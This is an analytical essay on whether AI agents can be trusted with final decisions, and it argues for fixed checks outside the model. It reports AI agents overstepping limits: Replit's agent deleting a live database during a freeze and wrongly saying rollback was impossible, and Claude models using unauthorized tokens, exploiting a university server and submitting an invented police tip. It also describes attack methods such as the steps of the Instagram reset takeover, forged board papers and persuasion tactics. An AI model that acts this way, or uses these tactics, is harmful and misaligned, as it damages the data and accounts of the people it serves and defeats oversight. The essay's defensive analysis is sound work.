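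Before deployment, a solver searches for any combination of facts that would lead the rules to break a stated security requirement. If it finds none, the rules meet that requirement for every combination the system can represent. The proof doesn't cover whether the facts are true. If the model marks an attacker's account number as the user's own, the rules will reach the wrong answer even though their logic is correct.

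The model's answers were good enough to stop nearly all the attacks in the tests. On a benchmark called AgentDyn, planted instructions succeeded in 3.6% to 11.1% of runs without a defence, depending on the model, and in at most 0.7% with ActGov. On another, AgentDojo, none succeeded with ActGov. But both benchmarks are older than ActGov, so nobody wrote their attacks to fool the model that fills in ActGov's facts.

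ActGov also measures how badly rules can fit an unfamiliar situation. When nobody was attacking it, an agent running DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 76.7% of AgentDyn's tasks without a defence, 60.0% with rules developed on similar tasks, and 10.0% with rules developed on AgentDojo. No attack succeeded under the AgentDojo rules, but they also kept the agent from completing most of its legitimate tasks.

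### Rules that a model writes

A company could have a model write new rules whenever the work changes. The policy engine would still make each decision by fixed rules, but the model would determine what those rules permit.

ActGov already works partly this way. A model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and attack records, the solver tests them, and administrators review them before deployment. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the human review, shortened the process and used less data. Attacks still succeeded in at most 0.7% of runs, but agents completed only 28.3% to 53.3% of harmless tasks, depending on which model drafted the rules. Because several things changed at once, the drop in completed tasks doesn't show how much the administrators contributed.

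Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, criticise ActGov for naming the administrators' step without explaining how it works. They also object that, without that step, the same model may both write the rules and be subject to them. The model learns from attack records that include attackers' own text, so an outsider could influence the rules.

Rules can also pass the solver's check of general security requirements and still not be what the company wanted. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by fixing the meaning of the requirements before a model writes the Cedar policy. In its example, a musician shares an album online. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. A model turns each sentence into a small condition, and a reviewer approves or rejects it in plain English. Software then combines the approved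 conditions into a target made up of requests the policy must allow and limits on what it may allow.

A verifier compares the policy with the target across every possible request. If they differ, it returns an example, and the model can then revise the policy but not the target. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule, the verifier produced a case in which the producer downloads an embargoed track.

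AutoCedar wrote policies for 200 requirements whose correct policies were known. Its policy was equivalent to the correct one in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs didn't finish. In the other 19, the policy satisfied its approved target but the target was wrong, and in 17 of those the target required the policy to allow something it should have refused. Real requirements would probably produce more errors of this kind, because a model wrote the test requirements from structured specifications, which made them more explicit than most company documents.

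The result shifts responsibility to whoever approves the target, and AutoCedar allows that reviewer to be another model. In the album example, a model reviewer approved a condition that lets any producer download an album's tracks, not just the producer of that album. Vatsa and colleagues use this condition to show how a reviewer could correct a mistake by sending back one sentence. The verifier would not have flagged the mistake, because the policy matched the approved condition. A model that both proposes and approves such conditions has the final say on what the policy means, even though a proof shows that the policy matches the target.

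Lee and Lee, of the Korea Trade Network, would let an agent draft a policy but never put it into force. They consider a system in which companies share trade documents under machine-readable agreements. A person must grant a single-use approval for the exact draft before the software will publish it, and the agent cannot create that approval. They concede that the agent can still influence what the person approves.

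Lee and Lee also show that an agent can change what a policy permits without editing its text. Their example agreement protects any field classed as an identity, including the consignee, the party that receives the goods. An agent could propose moving "consignee" to the class of public trade facts. When Lee and Lee tested this change against 344,512 possible requests, the system allowed 80 that it had previously refused and stopped removing the consignee's name from the data it released. A check that compared the old and new policy text passed this change and five similar ones. AI-generated labels in a system like Beyond Zero create the same risk, since a rule about confidential documents protects only those labeled confidential.

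Lee and Lee therefore send every change of classification to human review, along with any change that might loosen the policy. A literal reading of their original criteria for loosening missed 33 of the 69 edits to the policy text that changed access or weakened a duty. A broader reading caught all 69 but also flagged 15 edits that had no effect.

In their simulations, a central team would need one approver for every 20 to 138 participating organisations, depending mainly on how often each one submits drafts. They did not test whether approvers would notice a harmful reclassification, which looks like a routine correction to a label. Testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands, although their job was much easier because the danger was visible in the text in front of them.

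## Whether the party that decides can be persuaded

A customer who doesn't get a refund can write to the shop again and put the case differently. The new wording might work if a model reads the message and decides, but it changes nothing if the decision depends only on the order record and the amount.

A general argument against giving a model the final say is that the requester may be able to influence its decision. A decision may depend on facts the requester can't change, such as the order record, and on text the requester writes. If some texts lead to approval and others to refusal with the same facts, the requester can keep trying texts until one is approved. Rewording the text doesn't help if the decision ignores it.

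The argument doesn't prove that every undeserved request has a wording that works, because a model might refuse some requests in any wording. It also doesn't show how long the search would take. Both depend on the model, so researchers have to find out by testing.

Software can search for ways to persuade an agent. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025), simulated attackers try to get private information out of other people's agents, and their tactics came to include impersonation and forged consent. One of the paper's defences is to have the agent share nothing until the person concerned has agreed from their own authenticated account. But this rule is an instruction in a prompt, so it works only if the model follows it.

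Requesters have three main ways to influence a model. They can lie about who they are or what someone has approved, they can plead or apply pressure, and they can plant instructions in material the model reads for another purpose.

### False claims of identity and authority

Models tend to reject a bare claim of authority. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told five assistants that the user was one of their developers, and none accepted it. Abbas and Xu then asked the assistants to check the claim by questioning the user. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 each wrote a test, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although they had no records to check the answers against. ChatGPT also asked questions, but concluded that the answers could demonstrate knowledge but not identity. Claude declined to run a test.

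When Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral what the new status allowed, both said it gave the user no extra access. The assistants had no privileged tools to misuse, so the mistake did no damage. It would matter at a shop that let its model fill in a "verified" field and issued refunds based on that field. Abbas and Xu give no rates, so it isn't clear how often models make this mistake.

An unverified claim can also become more credible as agents pass it along. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) calls this verification-status laundering. For example, one agent notes that a supervisor reportedly authorized an action, and the note reaches the next agent without the warning that nobody had verified the authorization.

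*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often support agents accept false identities. In three of its tasks, someone poses as a customer at a support desk where the agent can issue refunds and change account details. Across 14 models, attacks succeeded in 4.0% of runs when the agent worked through the case alone and in 16.9% when it talked to a simulated user.

Three tasks are too few to give a reliable rate. The two set-ups also differ in several ways, so conversation may not explain the whole increase. The benchmark counts a run as a successful attack if it breaks any of the task's conditions. Some of those conditions can require the agent to complete something, so part of the figure may come from unfinished work.

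Across all eight kinds of attack in the benchmark, with a user present, attacks succeeded in 8.6% of runs against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 64.7% against GPT-5. Both models date from 2025, but newer tests don't suggest that the problem has gone away. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), a November benchmark, tests agents against impersonation, abuse of trust and psychological pressure. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 16.9% to 84.3% in Chinese and from 38.8% to 94.4% in English.

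The agents in that benchmark had tools for verifying what people told them, but every model checked unprompted less than 32% of the time. Ordinary software can fix this failure, since a policy engine can block a refund until the verification tool has returned a result.

An agent's suspicion of someone may also fail to carry over to a new conversation. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that had flagged someone's behaviour as suspicious. The same person then contacted it in a new private channel under its owner's name. The agent couldn't see the earlier history there, so it accepted the impostor as its owner, deleted files and handed over administrative access.

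### Appeals and pressure

Most persuasion research tests whether a model will do something its developer trained it to refuse, which is a little different from whether it will accept that someone is entitled to act. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated substances. They wrote prompts based on seven principles from the psychology of persuasion, such as deference to authority, liking and shared identity, and paired each with a similar prompt that left the principle out. In 126,000 conversations, the persuasive prompts raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

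Compliance rose for every combination of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19 of the 21. Appeals to authority raised it from 25% to 35%. Commitment, in which the model has already agreed to a milder request, raised it from 47% to 83%. The effect also varied substantially with how the researchers worded each principle, so trying different wordings could help someone persuade a model.

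These figures don't carry over directly to refunds. The models had no tools and no permissions to apply. Meincke and colleagues deliberately chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, so we can't infer how persuasion affects requests that a model always refuses. All three models were smaller, cheaper versions.

In an earlier study by the same group, persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. The smaller rise in the newer study may reflect some progress, since the newer models reason before answering and sometimes noted in that reasoning that the user was flattering them. But the earlier study also used an easier request, to insult the user, so the two increases aren't directly comparable.

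### A shop run by a model

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested how an AI agent handled pressure while running a real shop. The agent, called Claudius and based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over workplace chat. It could give discounts without anyone's approval, so it had the final say on what customers paid.

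Anthropic reports that its employees persuaded Claudius to give them many discount codes and got some items free, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When one employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days. Yet it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, so its training seems to have protected the public better than the shop's money.

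For the second phase, Anthropic moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, improved the tools and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to supervise as chief executive. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop revenue.

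The AI agents Claudius and Seymour ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. A second approval adds little protection if the argument that persuades one agent also persuades the other. Anthropic had more success with procedures, such as making Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Some of the improvement may also have come from customers, who had begun to tire of asking for deals.

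False claims still persuaded Claudius in the second phase. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one option. The confusion grew until Claudius announced that a member of staff had been elected the actual chief executive, and the organisers had to step in.

Anthropic then let journalists at The Wall Street Journal try both versions. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, describes the result in an article that To Vima republished. The first version kept to its rules while only a few people could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One reporter persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, to declare a free-for-all. Another cited a company rule that didn't exist, and Claudius cut every price to zero. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

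The second version refused price cuts for a while. Then a reporter produced forged board papers purporting to suspend Seymour's approval powers and halt all profit-making sales. Claudius passed the news on to Seymour, who eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

Anthropic had added no special defences, and the model had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic sells. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggest that the long conversation history may have made it harder for the model to keep track of its goals. A customer-facing product should therefore do better. Still, a minimum price in the checkout software would have prevented both giveaways, because neither the invented rule nor the forged papers could have changed it.

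Ahead of a Fortune conference in June 2026, about 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters tried to trick Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for the event. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana and rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that presented a request as officially approved. Rejecting the letter is encouraging, but it is a single case. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, took the refusal as reassurance about illegal goods. Claudius had also been good at refusing sensitive orders, but the Journal's journalists succeeded by asking for ordinary goods at a bad price.

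### Instructions planted in what the model reads

Prompt injection increasingly resembles the other two routes. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now look more like social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people, than like crude commands. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT that worked in 50% of tests. It was written as a routine work email that said the assistant had full authorization. OpenAI adds that filters placed in front of an agent usually miss such attacks, because detecting them means recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

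The most favourable results for a reviewer model come from Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026. It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and Codex. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm in real use, such as leaking data or committing fraud. Anthropic reports these success rates:

| Models | Permission setting | Attacks that succeeded |
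|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even with permission checks bypassed, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The zero under auto mode is therefore good evidence about the acting models but very weak evidence about the reviewer. The Codex figures are better evidence of the value of outside checks, since attacks succeeded less than a third as often under Auto-review as under full access. But the Auto-review setting also includes the sandbox, so the difference can't all be attributed to the reviewer.

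Each scenario was run ten times, so the test included only 72 different attacks. Even if those were a random sample of possible attacks, a model that resisted all 72 could still be vulnerable to about 4% of possible attacks. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models in the table. That made the comparison fairer, but it meant that nobody was searching for a weakness in the newer models, which is what the argument from search is about. Anthropic also notes that the test used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without either company's own browser safeguards, and that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

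On 26 August, less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described a successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main version worked in three of five runs, and that a variant worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Rehberger warns that these samples are too small to give a general success rate. Willison (2026) adds in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few cases auto mode blocked the agent's own attempt to stop the harmful code.

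The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs estimated how often a fixed set of attacks works, while Rehberger looked for one that worked, as a real attacker would. Both tested models that their developers have since replaced.

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases involving leaked secrets, uploads to outsiders or running an attacker's code. But people and automated systems testing it also found ways to mislead it into approving commands that the user hadn't approved. OpenAI was working on fixes, but doesn't expect this kind of system ever to provide deterministic guarantees. Hiding tool results from the reviewer, as Claude Code does, keeps text planted in those results from reaching the reviewer directly, but the text can still redirect the acting model.

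A system can also let outside text supply only some parts of an action. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, when the invoice says to pay account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but it has to take the recipient from the user. PROVISO learns this distinction from examples, so a clever enough text might still mislead it. A fixed rule could enforce the user's choice of recipient exactly. Whoever wrote the invoice could still inflate the amount, which is a reason to cap it as well.

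### How retries add up

A low success rate per attempt protects a shop much less if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of success per attempt.

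| Chance per attempt | 3 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 64.2% | 99.4% |

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. An average success rate of 1% might mean that one shop in 100 always gives way and the other 99 never do. In that case, 100 attempts on a single shop would have the same 1% chance of success as one attempt. But an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than the formula predicts. The journalists who emptied the vending machine learned this way, and they could read each other's attempts in a shared chat.

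A limit on attempts lowers the attacker's chance of success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, a shop that cuts the attacker off after three refusals reduces the overall chance from 63%, the figure for 100 attempts, to 3%. Claude Code and Codex both have limits of this kind, although they exist mainly to stop an agent from retrying repeatedly after its reviewer refuses.

Such a limit works only if the attacker can't easily get more of whatever the software counts. If it counts attempts per chat, the attacker opens a new chat. If it counts per account and accounts are free, 100 accounts with three attempts each give the attacker 300 attempts and a 95% chance of succeeding. The shop would do better to count refusals per order, because each new order has to be paid for. Under a strict limit, an honest customer who explains a problem badly may also use up all three attempts and then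 need to talk to a person.

The limit doesn't apply to attempts the shop never sees. An attacker who knows which model the shop uses can pay for access to the same model, test wordings in private and send only the one that worked best. It may work less well on the shop's system, since the attacker has to guess the system prompt. But some attacks that Trajectory Labs had tuned on a Claude model worked even on GPT-5.6 Sol, a different developer's model.

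Trying again doesn't help against a rule that doesn't depend on the text, such as the $500 limit, though a customer can still try to split a large refund into smaller ones.

### The people who did the job before

People can be persuaded too, sometimes easily. In a 2025 lawsuit, the cleaning-products company Clorox alleged that help-desk staff at its contractor Cognizant had reset passwords for a criminal in 2023 without checking who was calling. Clorox put the damage at about $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow help-desk service, not to manage its cybersecurity. An advisory that the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA updated in July 2025 warns of criminals who posed as employees and persuaded help desks to reset passwords and move login checks to devices the criminals controlled.

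These cases show that people can fail badly, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many such callers the staff turned away. The studies of models report failure rates, but none of them tested human support staff with the same false claims. It is therefore unclear whether current models are easier or harder to fool than a trained clerk.

There are reasons to think a model is easier to persuade than a person, and reasons to think it is harder. A human shopkeeper would probably have ended the conversation long before the 140th message, and would have been slower to believe that the board had abolished profit. But models don't get tired or embarrassed, and auto mode's block rate stayed flat over long sessions while the human testers' rate fell. OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model will eventually resist social engineering better than a person.

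It is much clearer that models are easier to attack at scale. A caller to a help desk has to spend minutes on each attempt, speak convincingly and risk being recorded. A message to an agent takes almost no effort, and software can write the next one. Wording that fools a model may work wherever that model is used, whereas a story that fools one clerk may not fool another. But a developer who fixes the weakness can protect every copy of the model at once, which staff training cannot do.

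Fortune reported in December 2025 that OpenAI considers prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, unlikely ever to be fully solved. The Decoder called that comparison misleading, and the difference in scale is one reason for caution. Still, the comparison suggests a practical test that OpenAI recommends to developers, which is to ask what controls a human employee would have in the same position and build those. For example, companies assume that some customers will fool their support staff, so they use software to cap the refunds that staff can give.

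A cap works for refunds because the loss is a sum of money, but it can't limit the damage from a password reset, where one mistake hands over the whole account. Abbas and Xu's rule is safer for resets, and it would also have protected a help desk staffed by people. It requires proof of identity to come from a separate security system, not from anything written in the conversation.

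## What deployed incidents show

In spring 2026, attackers used an AI support assistant to reset the passwords of thousands of Instagram accounts and take them over. Incidents like this are harder to interpret than experiments, because outsiders see only what the companies and the attackers choose to publish. To compare incidents, it helps to ask which component made the decision, what other check existed, whether that check worked, and whether a fixed rule would have stopped the harm.

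### The Instagram takeovers

Meta introduced the assistant in December 2025, according to MacRumors (2026). In March 2026 it announced that the assistant would be extended to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and could reset passwords. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first press report of the takeovers, reports that people who lost their accounts said they had no way to reach a human.

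The attack took a few minutes and no technical skill. Krebs on Security (2026) and Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, describe the steps that hackers showed in videos:

1. The attacker used a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else, to seem to be near the account owner's home. This kept Instagram's automatic protections from reacting.
2. The attacker asked for a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant.
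3. The attacker gave the target's username and asked the assistant to link a new email address.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address, and the attacker typed the code into the chat.
5. The chat displayed a button for resetting the password.

The code looked like a security check, but it proved only that the attacker could read the attacker's own email.

The takeovers began around 17 April, according to a listing by Maine's attorney general cited in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. Meta discovered them on 31 May, as instructions were spreading on Telegram. That weekend, hackers posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's chief master sergeant. Others advertised stolen short usernames, which can sell for large sums. Meta confirms that the Obama account was hacked but disputes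 that the hackers used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

On Monday 1 June, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company had fixed the problem. The next day, according to TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026), more users reported losing their accounts, and hackers on Telegram claimed that the method still worked. The new reports don't prove the hackers' claim, since some users may have only just noticed thefts that happened before the fix.

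Meta gave its own explanation on 5 June in letters to state attorneys general. Its letter to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), maintains that the support tool "functioned as intended". A user could ask the tool to send a reset link to their email address, and separate code was supposed to check that the address matched the one on the account. Because of a bug in that code, the system sent the link to addresses that did not match instead of rejecting the request.

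Meta told Maine that the incident potentially affected 20,225 people, SecurityWeek reports. The company counted users who had no two-factor authentication, whose passwords the tool had reset, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. It calls the total an upper bound because some of these people may have reset their own passwords.

### Did two-factor authentication hold?

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Quartz (2026) and The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the attackers bypassed it. According to Meta's letter, however, the attacker could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers who released the video also said their method failed on accounts that had it turned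 on.

Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* suggests that the confusion may have arisen because hackers could request a password reset for a protected account but couldn't take it over. That description of the exploit is probably right, because the people showing it off had little reason to understate what it could do.

Meta counted only accounts without two-factor authentication, so 20,225 is an upper bound only if attackers did not get past it on other accounts.

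### A persuaded model or a missing check

Schneier, a security researcher, describes the takeovers as people convincing a model. He expects that Meta has blocked this tactic, but argues that there are many others and that nobody can block them as a class. He concludes that chatbots aren't trustworthy enough for this job. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compares the assistant to human support staff whom a caller can trick.

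However, the published exchange contains hardly any persuasion. In the video that 404 Media describes, the attacker asked for the new address in a few short sentences, with no forged papers or sad story, and didn't need the 140 messages that a reporter used on the vending machine. If a simple request was enough, the assistant may never have been responsible for checking who was asking. That fits Meta's account, in which other software was supposed to do the check.

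Meta has a reason to favor that account, because a bug is less embarrassing than a product that is unsafe by design. Its letter includes neither the faulty code nor the assistant's instructions, so outsiders can't confirm the account. The tool could also have worked as intended, as Meta claims, and still have been poorly designed, if Meta intended the model to pass on any address it received.

Under either explanation, the assistant's request was enough to send the link, and no later check could refuse it. The model became the final arbiter by accident if Meta is right, or had that role and performed it badly if Schneier is. Comparing the new address with the one on file would have stopped the thefts either way, and Meta plans to repair that check before it brings the tool back. Schneier's point about endless tactics doesn't apply to this check, because an attacker can't change the address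 on file by typing into a chat.

The takeovers are therefore poor evidence of how easily models can be persuaded, but much better evidence that a reset needs a check outside the conversation. They also show a risk of relying on fixed rules. According to Meta, the part that failed was ordinary software, and it failed in the same way for about six weeks for anyone who knew the steps. Because the software was deterministic, the bug was easy to reproduce and fix, but attackers could also exploit it reliably.

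A strict comparison would also block rightful owners who have lost access to the old email address. According to a security blog cited by Krebs, relinking a lost address was one of the assistant's jobs. These owners would need another proof that doesn't depend on what they write, such as a code sent to a phone number already on the account. The Next Web assumes that a human agent would have verified the requester, but Clorox's allegations about its help desk make that less certain.

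### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database after he had told it to stop making changes. Replit lets customers create software by describing what they want. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was using the agent to build an application and posted about his experience online.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, which meant the agent could not change anything without his permission. But the agent ran a command that wiped records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state, but he tried anyway and it worked.

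The acting model made the decision. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation and did not restrict the agent's access, so the database accepted the command as it would have without the freeze. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, which drew much of the press attention. But a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, and the missing barrier would have mattered whatever the reason.

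Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating each customer's development database from the live one. With that separation, the same command would have destroyed only a test copy. This protection doesn't depend on how the agent interprets the word "freeze", and it was standard practice among software teams long before they had agents. Replit also announced a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change users' code.

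### Amazon and the Kiro outage

The second coding case is less clear, because Amazon rejects the press account of the cause. In mid-December 2025, a service run by Amazon's AWS was unavailable for 13 hours. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused the outage. Asked to make a change, the agent had reportedly chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports that a senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervening.

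Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it puts changes into effect, according to Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. But the agent was working with its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports that Amazon also says Kiro asks for authorization before any action by default, though this protects a system only while users leave the setting on.

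In a published reply, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), "not AI as the story claims". It argued that the same mistake could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it.

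The two sides also disagree about a second incident. In its reply, Amazon called the claim that another event affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, the company also said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the problem stayed inside Amazon, but outsiders can't settle the question. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS never published its internal report on the December outage.

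Accounts of the December outage conflict less than their headlines suggest. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, which concedes that they were involved. The agent apparently chose a destructive step and the role's permissions allowed it, and the outage would not have happened without both. An engineer might hold an excessive permission for years and never decide to delete a live environment. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error, but points out that an AI agent made this one.

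Amazon's defence is nonetheless a good argument for enforcing limits outside the model. If any tool or tired engineer could have done the same damage, a role without permission to delete the environment would have stopped either one. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that the earlier sign-off was easy to avoid, at least with the role Kiro's operator held.

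### Stolen permissions at Drift

In one large theft of company data, no model made a wrong decision. Drift is a chat assistant from Salesloft that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of them connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, which gave Drift a standing token that opened those records.

In August 2025, Google's threat researchers reported that thieves had stolen the assistant's tokens and used them between 8 and 18 August to copy data from many companies' Salesforce systems. Google later estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. The thieves did not need to persuade the assistant, because they could present the tokens to Salesforce themselves.

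Access therefore ultimately depended on Salesforce's ordinary permission check. The check worked as written, since the tokens were valid, but a valid token didn't prove that Drift was using it, so a better model inside Drift would have made no difference. Hardy's compiler had a similar problem because its permission to write a file didn't show on whose behalf it was writing.

The identity company Okta reported that someone had tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce system too, and had failed because Okta accepted connections only from a list of approved network addresses. A fixed rule stopped this attempt, whereas for most incidents the claim that such a rule would have helped is a guess.

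### Claude on other people's websites

Anthropic provides an unusually detailed set of cases from 2026, most of them without any outside attacker. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described things that Claude models had done on real websites during tests and employees' work. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic sorted the actions into four groups:

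- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- reaching data that a site had restricted with a token or a fee
- using URL shorteners, which give a web address a second, shorter form, to get around limits in Claude's own tool for fetching pages

Most of these incidents were what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't finish a task as given. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company is changing Claude's training to make this less likely.

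In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

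Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. Claude sent the police an invented witness statement. Its judgement failed in the kind of gap that advocates of model judgement expect a model to fill sensibly. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. This was the only check that worked, and it was outside Anthropic's control.

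Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September, and the police learned of it only when the company told them in October. They called the two-month delay unacceptable. Blocking all form submissions in the browser would have stopped the tip, but also any test that needed a form. Running the tests on copies of websites would have avoided both problems, and Anthropic has moved some of its evaluations offline.

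In several other cases, a fixed check was in place and Claude got past it. Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from the settings file for a local government's property map and used them to query the map's server directly. While helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, the same model took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. The servers accepted the requests because the tokens were valid, but as with Drift, checking that a token was valid couldn't establish whether its bearer was entitled to use it.

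When Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university tool it needed for a scientific analysis, it found a script on the university's server that would return any file. It used the script to get the script's own code, found a flaw in it, and used the flaw to run commands on the server. A rule on Anthropic's side that limited the agent to approved sites and types of request could have stopped this without relying on the university to fix its software. The rule would have to apply to a request's final destination, however, because checking only the address as written may miss a shortened link.

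PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), reports that Anthropic thinks the cases had minimal effect on the world. Anthropic also thinks some of them might not have happened if the tests had clearly stated the targets, permitted actions and network limits. Yang and colleagues similarly found that adding one sentence about limits sharply reduced reviewers' errors. But Anthropic accepts that users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it doesn't rely on clear wording alone.

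Anthropic responded mainly by turning off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports this step. The company is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment, and acknowledges that training alone isn't yet sufficient. It has also built a tool that blocked all of the described cases, but this is weak evidence of how the tool would handle new ones, because the developers already knew about these. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed the disclosure but argued that it showed the need for independent verification.

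### Two failures in security testing

More serious incidents occurred in tests of Claude's hacking ability, where the developers had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet.

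A model can't judge its authority well if its instructions are wrong about where it is operating. In these tests, Claude was allowed to attack simulated companies but not real ones, and its prompt described every target as simulated. Claude might still have noticed signs that a target was real, but the tests should not have depended on that. The plan included a fixed barrier, a network with no outside access, but it was missing.

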